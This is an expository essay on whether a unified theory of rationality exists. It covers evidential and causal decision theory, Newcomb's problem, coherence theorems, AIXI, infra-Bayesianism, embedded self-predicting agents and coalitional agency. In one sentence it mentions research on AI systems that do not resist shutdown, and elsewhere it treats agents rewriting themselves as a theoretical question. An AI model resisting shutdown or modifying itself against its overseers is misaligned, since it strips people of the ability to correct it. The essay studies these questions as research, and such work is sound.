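# Is there a unified theory of rationality? How to test the idea, and how to analyse particular problems of agency without one

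## What a theory of rationality is, and what a unified one would have to do

A theory of rationality is an account of what an agent ought to believe given its evidence, and what it ought to do given its beliefs and aims. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have built many such theories, most of them for one kind of problem, such as placing bets or learning from data. A unified theory would replace these with one compact set of principles that determine the right beliefs and the right action for any agent in any situation. No candidate has won general acceptance, and whether such a theory exists is an open question.

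Cole Wyeth, who works on mathematical models of agents, wrote in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that there may be no useful "grand unified theory of rationality". In that case, he wrote, the best anyone can do is analyse particular problems of cognition and agency, the ones that matter most or keep coming up. He added that he wouldn't go this far himself, and that he would not be surprised if part of the subject does unify and looks a lot like evidential decision theory (roughly, the rule of choosing the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen). In a later exchange under his essay *"We are confused about agency"*, he said more firmly that he sees no a priori reason to expect an elegant unified theory for agents with limited time and computing power. Some of the people who replied to him think such a theory can be found.

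### Agents, priors and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency explains that, in the broadest sense, an agent is anything that acts on something else, though philosophers usually keep the word for beings that act intentionally. Decision theorists need a sense between these two, in which an agent is a system that has options and whose choice among them depends on what it has observed. People and chess programs are both agents in this sense.

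*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the standard formal model, in which an agent alternates between taking actions and receiving observations. The agent's history is the record of its actions and observations so far. A policy is a function that takes any history and returns the next action, so it is a complete plan, including for circumstances that never come up.

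For example, suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. (The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, but the numbers are invented.) She thinks the exam is equally likely to be hard or easy. These probabilities, which she holds before any observation, are her prior. If the exam is easy, she will pass with probability 0.9 whether she studies or not. If it is hard, she will pass with probability 0.7 if she studies and 0.1 if she doesn't. Passing is worth 10 to her, and the effort of studying is worth −4.

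The expected utility of an act is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(s if a) × U(a, s)

Here *a* is the act, *s* runs over the possible states of the world, and U(a, s) is the value of doing *a* in state *s*. The student's overall chance of passing is 0.8 if she studies and 0.5 if she doesn't. Studying therefore comes to 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4, and not studying to 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she should not study.

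Then she hears that a friend of the same ability sat the exam without studying and failed. Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising beliefs. For each hypothesis *h* she multiplies its prior probability by the probability of the evidence *e* under that hypothesis, and then rescales so that everything sums to one:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The friend had a 0.9 probability of failing if the exam is hard and 0.1 if it is easy, so she now gives "hard" a probability of 0.9. Her chance of passing is now 0.72 if she studies and 0.18 if she doesn't, which makes studying worth 3.2 and not studying worth 1.8, so she should now study. If the friend had passed, not studying would have been worth more, so her best policy is to study only if the friend fails.

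A dominance argument recommends an act because it is better than another in every state of the world, but it can fail when the states depend on the acts. The student might argue that she will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so she may as well not bother. This argument fails because whether she passes depends on what she does. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the usual repair, which is to admit only states that are independent of the acts. "Independent" can mean that the act has no causal influence on the state, or that the act is no evidence about the state. The difference doesn't matter for the student, because studying is evidence of passing only by helping to cause it.

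### Newcomb's problem

The case in which it does make a difference comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A being predicts people's choices and, so far as anyone knows, has never been wrong about the agent's. There are two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. The being has already made its prediction, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

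| | The being expected one box | The being expected two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Nothing the agent does now can cause a past prediction to have been different, so the probability that the million is in the box, call it *q*, is the same for both acts. If a dollar counts the same whatever the total:

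- opaque box only: *q* × 1,000,000
- both boxes: *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of *q*. This is the dominance argument again, this time applied to a state that the act cannot influence.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility once you condition on taking it. Suppose that the being is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the agent makes. Then:

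- opaque box only: *p* × 1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

At 99 percent accuracy these come to $990,000 and $11,000, the figures in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Setting the two lines equal gives 2,000,000 × *p* = 1,001,000, or *p* = 0.5005. So an agent who follows EDT takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent.

That low threshold helps answer the common objection that the problem is science fiction. With T dollars in the transparent box and M in the opaque one, the threshold is 1/2 + T/(2M). If the sure sum rises to $100,000, the threshold is still only 55 percent. Everitt and colleagues point to spouses who judge whether a partner will be faithful, employers who judge whether an employee is trustworthy, and parents who guess at their children's intentions. These predictors are far from perfect, but they often do a good deal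 better than chance. A predictor who can read an AI system's source code could do better still.

In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the formulas for CDT and EDT differ in only one term. Let *s* be the hidden state of the world (here, whether the million is in the box). To evaluate an act *a*, CDT weights the hidden states by P(s), the probability they had anyway, while EDT weights them by P(s | a), their probability given that the agent does *a*. An older formulation, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, assumes a probability distribution over outcomes for each act. That works when it is clear what the distribution is, but in Newcomb's problem it isn't, and CDT and EDT specify it differently. The instruction to "maximise expected utility" is therefore incomplete, since two people can agree on every probability in the story and the value of every outcome and still disagree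 about what to do.

Neither of the two ways of filling the gap is plainly wrong. The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Defenders of CDT reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the problem is an odd one that rewards irrationality, and that even someone who finds the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can also point to a case described by Everitt and colleagues, in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and causes unpleasant side effects. If someone hands you a kitten, petting it would be pleasant and can't give you the parasite. But hosts are more likely than other people to pet kittens, so petting it is evidence that you have the parasite. Under EDT you should not pet it, which seems silly. A defender of EDT can answer that if hosts and non-hosts behave differently, your own behaviour does tell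 you something about which you are. That is true, but it is less clear that it gives you a reason not to pet the kitten.

Horwich argued in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that everyday choices don't settle the dispute. Philosophers' opinions don't settle it either. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4 percent favoured two boxes, 21.3 percent favoured one, and the rest chose neither. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports that in a 2020 survey two boxes still led, by 39.0 to 31.2 percent, and a larger share of respondents had a definite view.

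### What the theory is for

People may disagree partly because they want different things from a theory. In the introduction to his essay series *Meta-theory of rationality*, Wyeth asks when a theory is useful for building agents, for describing agents, or for becoming a better agent, and how far the answers should be connected. Newcomb's problem, for example, is a different question for each of these purposes.

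An adviser talks to an agent who is already standing in front of the boxes. The prediction has been made, and the agent can only choose how many boxes to take. Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents, holds that a theory of rationality should provide this kind of advice, on how to become more rational. This is harder than it sounds. Bayesian probability theory defines precisely what it means for beliefs to be consistent, but as Wyeth notes, it doesn't include a method for repairing inconsistent ones.

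Someone who wants to describe agents asks what the person in front of the boxes will do. The predictor has this task, and doesn't need a view about which choice is rational. Psychologists and computational cognitive scientists have a similar task. Wyeth, in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful?*, warns against conflating their project with the search for an ideal, since there could be a concise theory of intelligence that human brains don't use.

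Before the prediction is made, a designer chooses what kind of agent will meet the predictor. On anyone's view, the designer then has strong reasons to build a one-boxer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even defenders of CDT can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box when the moment comes. These judgments seem contradictory only if one expects a single verdict to guide both the designer and the adviser.

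Designers also have reason to care less about elegance. Wyeth's example is the Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. He finds it much less elegant and much more limited than AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, but thinks it has probably been far more useful in practice because engineers can turn its simplifying assumptions into working algorithms.

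### Action theory, policy theory, agent theory

Wyeth also sorts theories by what they evaluate. An action theory is about the best action. A policy theory is about the best policy when the environment may read the policy directly. An agent theory is about the best agent to build physically, given limits on computing power and all other physical constraints. Each kind of theory makes fewer simplifying assumptions than the one before it.

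In an action theory, the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions. Nobody can look inside the agent and see what it is going to do. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption dualism, and they note that it is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, which helps to explain why AI researchers rely on it so heavily. A policy theorist drops the assumption that the agent's way of choosing is private, but still treats the policy as an abstract function that needs no resources to compute and can't break. An agent theorist drops that assumption too, and treats the agent as an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it reasons about, and a bounded one, with finite time and memory. Two programs that implement the same policy may differ in speed, and the better program on one machine may not run on another.

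At the level of actions, the contents of the opaque box are an unknown fact about the environment, and the agent takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. At the level of policies, the being reads the agent's policy, and if it does so without error, the choice is between a policy that earns $1,000,000 and one that earns $1,000. At the level of agents, Nozick's problem has no answer yet, because he didn't specify how the being makes its predictions. If it runs a copy of the agent and watches, only the agent's behaviour matters. If it scans the circuitry for features that usually go with one-boxing, two machines that would always choose alike could find different sums in the box, so the designer needs to know which features those are.

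This is partly why Wyeth is sceptical that agent theory can produce general results. He discusses Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's proposal to treat the agent as a string of bits inside a larger computation and find the best way to set those bits. He sees no reason to think the answer would stay the same under a different model of computation, so the best agent may depend on the universe it is in.

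Most philosophers treat EDT, like CDT, as a theory of acts. A textbook chapter called *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* states EDT as the principle that rational agents choose acts at least as desirable as the alternatives, and it doesn't mention policies. A philosopher who takes one box on evidential grounds thinks it is the right thing to do now, even though the prediction has already been made, so she disagrees with the two-boxer about how to act. Wyeth originally classed CDT more or less as an action theory and EDT as a policy theory, which would make them answers to different questions. That classification is contestable, and in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful?* he himself loosely counts EDT as an action theory.

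Everitt and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the fact that EDT has two natural extensions to an agent that acts repeatedly, whereas CDT has one. An agent using EDT can treat either its next action alone or its entire future policy as evidence about what it will observe. The two versions agree when only one decision remains, so they give the same answer in the original problem. Only the version that conditions on the whole policy is a policy theory in Wyeth's sense.

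### What "unified" demands

A theory that deserved the name would have to meet four demands, and they don't sit easily together.

A unified theory of rationality would have to cover every problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that decision theory should address all possible decision problems, not just the realistic ones. In its strongest form, this requirement includes questions about acts, policies and agents, and about belief as well as choice. A theory that answers one kind of problem under stated assumptions, and claims nothing outside them, is partial. A partial theory may still be a good one, as CDT is for an agent whom nobody is predicting.

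A unified theory would also have to use one set of principles throughout, because anyone can achieve coverage by writing a long list with a separate rule for each problem. Wyeth describes the best case as an algorithm that would fit in half a page of a textbook. The principles would also have to settle what "maximise expected utility" leaves open, including the choice between P(s) and P(s | a) and the choice of prior. If the student had started out certain that the exam was easy, the probability of "hard" would have been zero, and no news about her friend could have changed her mind, because zero times anything is zero. Wyeth says that an agent with a sufficiently mistaken prior may never learn that it was wrong. He expects reasonable priors to reach agreement in practice as the evidence comes in, and some theorems support this, but someone still has to specify which priors are reasonable.

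Bounded agents would have to be able to use the theory. The student had two hypotheses and two options, and could do the sums by hand. A real agent faces more hypotheses than it could ever list, and every calculation takes time and energy. The principles would have to cover how long to deliberate and what to believe about the result of an unfinished calculation. Wyeth's own doubts are mostly about this requirement. He thinks expected utility maximisation works quite well for ideal agents, but he doesn't expect anything very clean for bounded ones.

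The remaining demand is reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if, on examining its own way of deciding, it would not choose to replace it. An agent that follows CDT is not reflectively stable. Suppose it learns on Monday that a being with 99 percent accuracy will examine it on Tuesday, and it can rewrite itself before then. Rewriting itself as a one-boxer would cause a favourable prediction, so CDT's own formula gives an expected $990,000 for the rewrite and $11,000 for staying as it is, and the agent rewrites itself. But if another being had already examined it on Sunday, the agent could no longer change that prediction and would see no reason to give up the extra $1,000 there. It therefore becomes an agent that takes one box if the examination comes after the rewrite and two if it came before.

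A defender of CDT can refuse the demand. If some situations reward irrational dispositions, then a rational agent will sometimes want to have one, and this is no objection to CDT's standard for judging acts. The reply is consistent, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes for a unified theory, because it judges acts and agents by different standards. EDT also has trouble here. Wyeth says it "does not tile", which means that an agent following EDT would not reliably choose successors that follow it too. He suspects that such an agent might modify itself in increasingly arcane ways and end up with a policy that no clean theory describes, though he thinks one could still work out how it behaves on the problems people care about.

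## The candidates for a single theory and how far each reaches

Bayesian expected utility is the oldest candidate and has by far the most support. Most of its rivals keep much of it but change the prior, the form of the hypotheses, or what the agent tries to predict. Richard Ngo's work on coalitional agency departs furthest from it, because it drops the assumption that an agent has a single set of goals.

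### Expected utility and the threat of exploitation

The usual argument that beliefs should obey the laws of probability is that an agent whose beliefs break them can be offered a Dutch book, a set of bets that it considers fair individually but that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6. It will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and $0.60 for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent spends $1.20 to get $1. If both probabilities were 0.4, it would sell both tickets for a total of $0.80 and owe $1.

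A bookmaker can exploit bad updating too. The student who was deciding whether to study gave a hard exam a probability of 0.5, and moved to 0.9 when she heard that her friend had failed. Suppose she plans to move only to 0.7, and a bookmaker knows this. Before the news arrives, he makes two deals with her:

- She pays $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if the exam is hard. If it turns out that the friend passed, he cancels the ticket and refunds her.
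- They bet $0.10 at even odds on the friend's result, and she wins if the friend failed.

Both deals are fair by her current probabilities. If the friend passed, she gets her refund and loses $0.10. If the friend failed, she wins $0.10, but she then thinks the ticket is worth only $0.70. The bookmaker buys it back at that price, which costs her $0.20. She ends up $0.10 poorer in both cases.

The money pump is the counterpart for preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay $1 for each improvement. It starts with cherries, swaps them for bananas, swaps the bananas for apples and swaps the apples for cherries, paying $1 each time. It now has the fruit it started with and $3 less, and its preferences give it a reason to make the same trades again.

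An agent could avoid these losses by refusing to trade, or by noticing where the trades lead. Defenders of the arguments usually answer that the bookmaker only exposes an existing inconsistency. Under the student's plan, for example, the same ticket has two prices.

Two theorems turn this sort of consistency into a full theory of choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent who chooses between lotteries with known probabilities, and they assumed four things about its preferences:

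- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever it gets the rest of the time.

They proved that such an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, and that this function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Leonard Savage didn't assume that probabilities are known. He defined an act as a function from states of the world to consequences, and assumed that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of all such functions. His best-known other assumption is the sure-thing principle, on which the ranking of two acts can't depend on states where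 they have the same consequence. He derived both a probability distribution and a utility function from these and some more technical conditions.

Savage confined his theory to "small worlds", problems simple enough that someone can list the relevant states and acts in advance. He did not think people could run their whole lives by the theory. He also treated the states as independent of the acts, so his theorem can't settle Newcomb's problem.

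Completeness is the most contested assumption, largely because of a debate about AI. Many writers on AI safety have claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent that does not act as an expected utility maximiser risks following a dominated strategy, meaning one worse than another available to it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended the weaker claim that such arguments reveal a pressure on agents to become goal-directed. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replied that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid the risk of dominated strategies. Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage all assume completeness, and their conclusions concern how an agent's preferences can be represented, not whether the agent can be exploited.

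Showing that an agent with incomplete preferences is exploitable would require a money pump for completeness. Suppose an agent prefers a month in Rome with $100 to a month in Rome without it, and has no preference between a month in Tokyo and either of these. It isn't indifferent, because if it were indifferent between Tokyo and Rome without the money, it would prefer Rome with the money to Tokyo. Starting with Rome and the $100, it may swap for Tokyo, and then swap Tokyo for Rome without the money. It has then lost $100, even though it never chose something it liked less than what it had.

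Thornley answers that the agent can adopt a rule never to choose an option worse than one it turned down earlier. If it has given up Rome with the $100, it will refuse Rome without it, and the pump fails. Its choice between Tokyo and Rome now depends on what it has already refused, which may be a little odd but isn't a loss. Thornley has since used incomplete preferences in a proposal for AI systems that don't resist shutdown.

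Some readers who replied to *There are no coherence theorems* said that the title was wrong, because the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence, and that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness. Others preferred a looser definition that counts any result of the form "if you avoid this kind of self-defeating behaviour, we can view you as having that kind of consistency" as a coherence theorem. To clear up confusions about such arguments, johnswentworth (2024) used a setting without lotteries in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. Each action in this setting fully determines the next state, and values attach to the state at some final time. Suppose an agent steers to X when it could have reached Y, and from a different starting point steers to Y when it could have reached X. No strict ranking of the final states explains both choices.

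Both sides seem partly right. This is easiest to see when an agent's preferences are incomplete because it prefers one option to another only if several criteria agree. Suppose an agent cares about money and free time, and won't weigh one against the other. It gets an offer worth +10 in money and −1 in time, and later one worth −1 in money and +10 in time. If it turns down both, it misses a net gain of 9 on each criterion, so it should judge whole policies rather than single offers, and accept both. More generally, if the agent can randomise between policies, any policy that no other policy beats on its criteria will maximise some weighted sum of them. An onlooker can therefore describe the agent as maximising expected utility in that problem. But the weights may differ in the next problem, so this doesn't show that the agent has one fixed utility function, which the stronger claims about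 AI require.

### AIXI

Savage's theorem allows an agent to start with almost any probabilities. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, specifies them. At step *t* the agent chooses the action aₜ that maximises

Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

where

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that output e₁…eₘ when fed a₁…aₘ

Each *e* is a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*, and *m* is the last step that counts. The sums average over what the agent might perceive. The formula uses maxima because the agent will choose its later actions based on what it has seen by then. The function ξ serves as a prior. Every program that could be producing the percepts gets a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program with about a millionth.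 A program that fails to reproduce the percepts so far drops out of the sum, so the formula covers learning as well as planning.

This is attractive because the agent has to know so little. Hutter and others have shown that if the true environment is a program 1,000 bits long, the agent's total expected prediction error over its entire future is at most about 1,000 bits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the framework as the best current understanding of machine intelligence in the limit. In the introduction to his essay series *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth proposes it as a central paradigm for the study of agents. He expects that many of AIXI's alleged failures can be repaired within the theory or won't arise in practice.

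The failures arise because AIXI's model of the world doesn't include AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI considers only environments that a program can approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI in this way. So when the environment contains another AIXI, the true environment is not among its hypotheses, and the guarantee about prediction error no longer applies. The prior also depends on the choice of programming language, and a bad choice can permanently ruin the agent's behaviour.

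The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. It puts a universal prior over entire interaction histories, actions included, and conditions on each action it considers. An action then counts as evidence about which program is generating the history, so joint AIXI follows a version of evidential decision theory.

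People had generally assumed, without proof, that this agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter found a very simple environment in which its predictions do fail, where each percept is a copy of the agent's last action. They showed that for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint predictor never converges to predicting the copy, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of percepts shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI's predictor, which treats actions as inputs, learns this environment easily.

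The universal distribution doesn't add up to one, because some programs stop producing output. It might give 0.6 to the next bit being 1 and 0.1 to its being 0, with 0.3 left over. The standard repair rescales the two numbers to about 0.86 and 0.14. After this rescaling, the joint predictor learns every deterministic environment of the relevant kind, including the copying one, whatever actions it is given. Its failure in the copying environment must therefore have come from the leftover probability, since even before rescaling, the probability it gave the wrong bit became negligible compared with the probability it gave the right one.

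Both results are limited. No program could generate the bad action sequence, and joint AIXI might never choose it, so it remains open whether the agent behaves well in reasonable environments. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer a more elaborate approach that uses reflective oracles, which they call excellent and perhaps underappreciated. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. It avoids paradox by randomising some of its answers. Suppose a program queries whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong. An AIXI whose hypotheses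 are programs with access to such an oracle is itself one of those programs, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like itself. An ordinary computer can approximate some reflective oracles better and better over time, though it can never determine how close it has come. Wyeth and Hutter's main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself.

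Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, showed that the oracle also handles patterns like the one that defeated joint AIXI. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no rule that a program could capture. The proof compares the universal predictor with a rival that predicts the even bits by the rule and uses the universal predictor's forecasts for the odd ones. With a reflective oracle, this rival is one of the predictor's hypotheses, so its total advantage over the predictor is bounded, and the predictor must learn the rule. The same method works for probabilistic patterns, such as when certain bits are known only to be 1 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. Kusum's results cover prediction, but not what an agent should do with the forecasts.

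### Infra-Bayesianism

Kusum uses the term "incomplete model" for a hypothesis that describes part of the world and leaves the rest open. Such hypotheses are the basic unit of belief in Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme, which aims to prove guarantees about how well agents learn and act. The programme starts from a weakness in ordinary Bayesian learning, whose strongest guarantees require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. A realistic agent can't meet this requirement, because the world contains the agent itself and other things at least as complicated. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. Such a set can represent Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which one can't sensibly express in probabilities. The agent values each policy by its expected result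 under the worst distribution in the set for that policy, and chooses the one with the highest value.

Updating needs care, as an invented example shows. A farmer will get one of two fields on the toss of a coin, and has no basis for putting a probability on whether the summer will be dry or wet. The east field already has melons in it, worth 10 if the summer is dry and 0 if it is wet. In the west field he can plant wheat, which brings 4 in either case, or rice, which brings 2 in a dry summer and 8 in a wet one. Before the toss, he works out the value of each plan:

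| Plan for the west field | Dry summer | Wet summer | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheat | ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7 | ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Rice | ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6 | ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 4 | 4 |

So he plans to plant rice. The coin then gives him the west field. If he now forgets about the melons, wheat guarantees 4 and rice only 2, so he drops his plan, although he has learned nothing about the weather.

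The infra-Bayesian update avoids this. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe each member of the set as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and *b* is a fixed amount of value. When the agent observes an event L, the pair changes as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

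Here μL keeps only the part of μ that fits the observation, and *g* is the return the agent cares about. The rule adds the expected return from the branches that didn't happen to *b*. For the farmer, this adds ½ × 10 = 5 for a dry summer and 0 for a wet one. Rice still scores 6 and 4 and wheat 7 and 2, so he sticks with rice. (A final rescaling doesn't affect the ranking.) If the set has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. An agent who forgets the melons will keep overturning its own plans. That is the reply to the objection that the melons are gone and shouldn't matter any more.

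Kosoy's programme measures success by regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what it could have earned had it known the right hypothesis from the start. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) she studied an agent that chooses repeatedly among options whose results come from sets of distributions. She proved upper bounds on its regret and lower bounds that no method can beat. In one special case her upper bound grows like D²√N, where D is the dimension of the problem and N the number of rounds, so the average regret per round falls towards zero as N grows. Earlier work had already achieved D√N for that case. Kosoy left open when such methods are computationally feasible and how to extend them to environments that the agent's actions change. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) are later papers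 on the same family of problems.

Irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls traps, are harder. Suppose one of two levers pays $1 a day for ever, the other pays nothing, and the first pull is final. An agent that doesn't know which lever is which will choose wrongly with a probability of at least one half in one of the two possible worlds. Its average regret in that world never falls below 50 cents a day, no matter how long it lives or how it reasons. No regret bound that covers both worlds can therefore shrink to zero, and using sets of distributions doesn't change this. One response is to assume that traps don't exist. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning instead gives the agent an adviser who knows how to avoid them. This is sensible for an AI system with a human overseer, but it isn't a principle for every agent.

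Experiments have only begun. Aryal and colleagues present what they call the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It had lower worst-case regret than standard learners in an environment with Knightian uncertainty, and it chose the strategy with the highest payoff in Newcomb's problem. The lower worst-case regret isn't very surprising, since the infra-Bayesian learner optimises for worst cases and the standard learners don't. Choosing the sets is a more serious problem. If a set is too wide, every option has an equally bad worst case and the learner has no reason to choose between them. Someone must decide which uncertainties get probabilities, and this seems about as hard as choosing a prior.

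### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, return to the idea behind joint AIXI and ask what it implies for agents that meet others like themselves. Their agents have beliefs about "universes", which are hypotheses about everything, including the agent's own behaviour. An earlier variant, Self-AIXI, also predicts its own actions, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. In the new theory, an agent can learn something about the rest of the world by observing its own actions.

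The central example is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent who thinks the twin will cooperate with a fixed probability *q*, whatever the agent does, values cooperating at 2*q* and defecting at 1 + 2*q*, so it defects. If the agent instead thinks the twin will match its choice with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p* = 3 − 2*p*, so cooperating is better whenever *p* is above 0.75. For an exact copy, *p* is 1, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

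This is ordinary evidential reasoning, and causal decision theorists will raise their usual objection to it. Meulemans and colleagues add an explanation of where the correlation comes from. A universe with two agents that run the same 1,000-bit program takes only a little more than 1,000 bits to describe, whereas two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore favours worlds in which similar agents behave alike. Meulemans and colleagues proved that every prior of this type links the agent to its environment in some universes, and that the link can be as strong as you like, whichever programming language you use to measure length. They also note that a strong link in the prior doesn't always improve the agent's predictions.

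The theory first has to solve a circular problem. For two agents to learn to predict each other, each must start by assigning some probability to the other's actual policy. But each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs. If the first agent adds the second's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change, so the second agent must add the new one, and so on. Reflective oracles break this circle, as does a new construction called the reflective universal inductor, a universal predictor that its own hypotheses can query.

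With that in place, Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents' predictions converge to the truth and that their behaviour settles into what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best by its own beliefs. The predictions are only guaranteed to converge for what actually happens. An agent that always defects gets little evidence about what would have followed if it had cooperated, so its beliefs about that can stay wrong. The agents reach the stronger equilibrium, which takes into account the real similarities between them, only under further conditions. The theory therefore shows how cooperation between similar agents can be rational, but doesn't show that they will cooperate.

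Limited planning causes another problem. Meulemans and colleagues proved that an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, and relies on its self-model for everything beyond that, may never converge on its best response. This can happen even in a simple computable environment to which the agent gives non-zero prior probability. The proof also covers Self-AIXI and refutes a conjecture by its inventors. Agents built on the reflective universal inductor avoid the problem if their planning depth grows without limit, but a bounded agent can't plan that way.

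Meulemans and colleagues chose to evaluate single actions, partly because this requires the same kind of conditional probability that today's AI models estimate. They set aside theories that evaluate whole policies because these are hard to express in their framework. In Wyeth's terms, they have an action theory for agents that are part of the world, but it does not determine which policy is best or which agent to build.

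### Coalitional agency

All of these theories assume that the agent has one goal, whether it is a utility function or a stream of reward. Richard Ngo questioned this assumption in *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025). He wants a scale-free theory, in which the same principles describe the parts of a mind, a whole person and an organisation. He proposes that an agent is a coalition of smaller agents that have their own goals and find it worthwhile to act together. An agent with incomplete preferences is then easy to understand as a committee whose members haven't agreed how to trade off their aims.

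Expected utility theory already has an account of such committees. John Harsanyi proved that if every member and the group as a whole maximise expected utility, and the group goes along with whatever all its members agree on, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. But members may lie about their utilities. Suppose Ann rates a beach holiday at 6 and a mountain holiday at 4, while Bob rates them at 3 and 7. With equal weights, the totals are 9 and 11, so the group should choose the mountains. If Ann reports 10 and 0 instead, the totals become 13 and 7, and the group chooses the beach. A theory of coalitions has to explain why members would be honest and why they would stay. Honesty is hard to guarantee. When there are three or more options and members may rank them in any order, the only deterministic voting rule that never rewards lying and allows any option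 to win is to let one member decide.

Ngo presents his work as a research direction and has not yet offered axioms or a rule for choosing actions. For now, the work is a reason to doubt that the right theory will be centred on a single utility function.

The table rates each candidate against the four demands on a unified theory. Some ratings are debatable, especially in the last column, where there are almost no proven results.

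| Candidate | Covers every problem | One set of principles that settles the answer | Bounded agents can use it | Reflectively stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian expected utility | Partly: works well when states don't depend on acts | Partly: leaves open the prior and how acts bear on states | In small problems only | No for CDT; doubtful for EDT |
| AIXI | No: leaves out worlds that contain AIXI or can alter it | Nearly: one formula, plus a choice of programming language | No | No: it can't represent a change to itself |
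| Infra-Bayesianism | Partly: allows incomplete hypotheses and predictors, but traps remain | Partly: leaves open which uncertainties get probabilities | In small test problems so far | Partly: the agent keeps to its earlier plans, but may not choose successors like itself |
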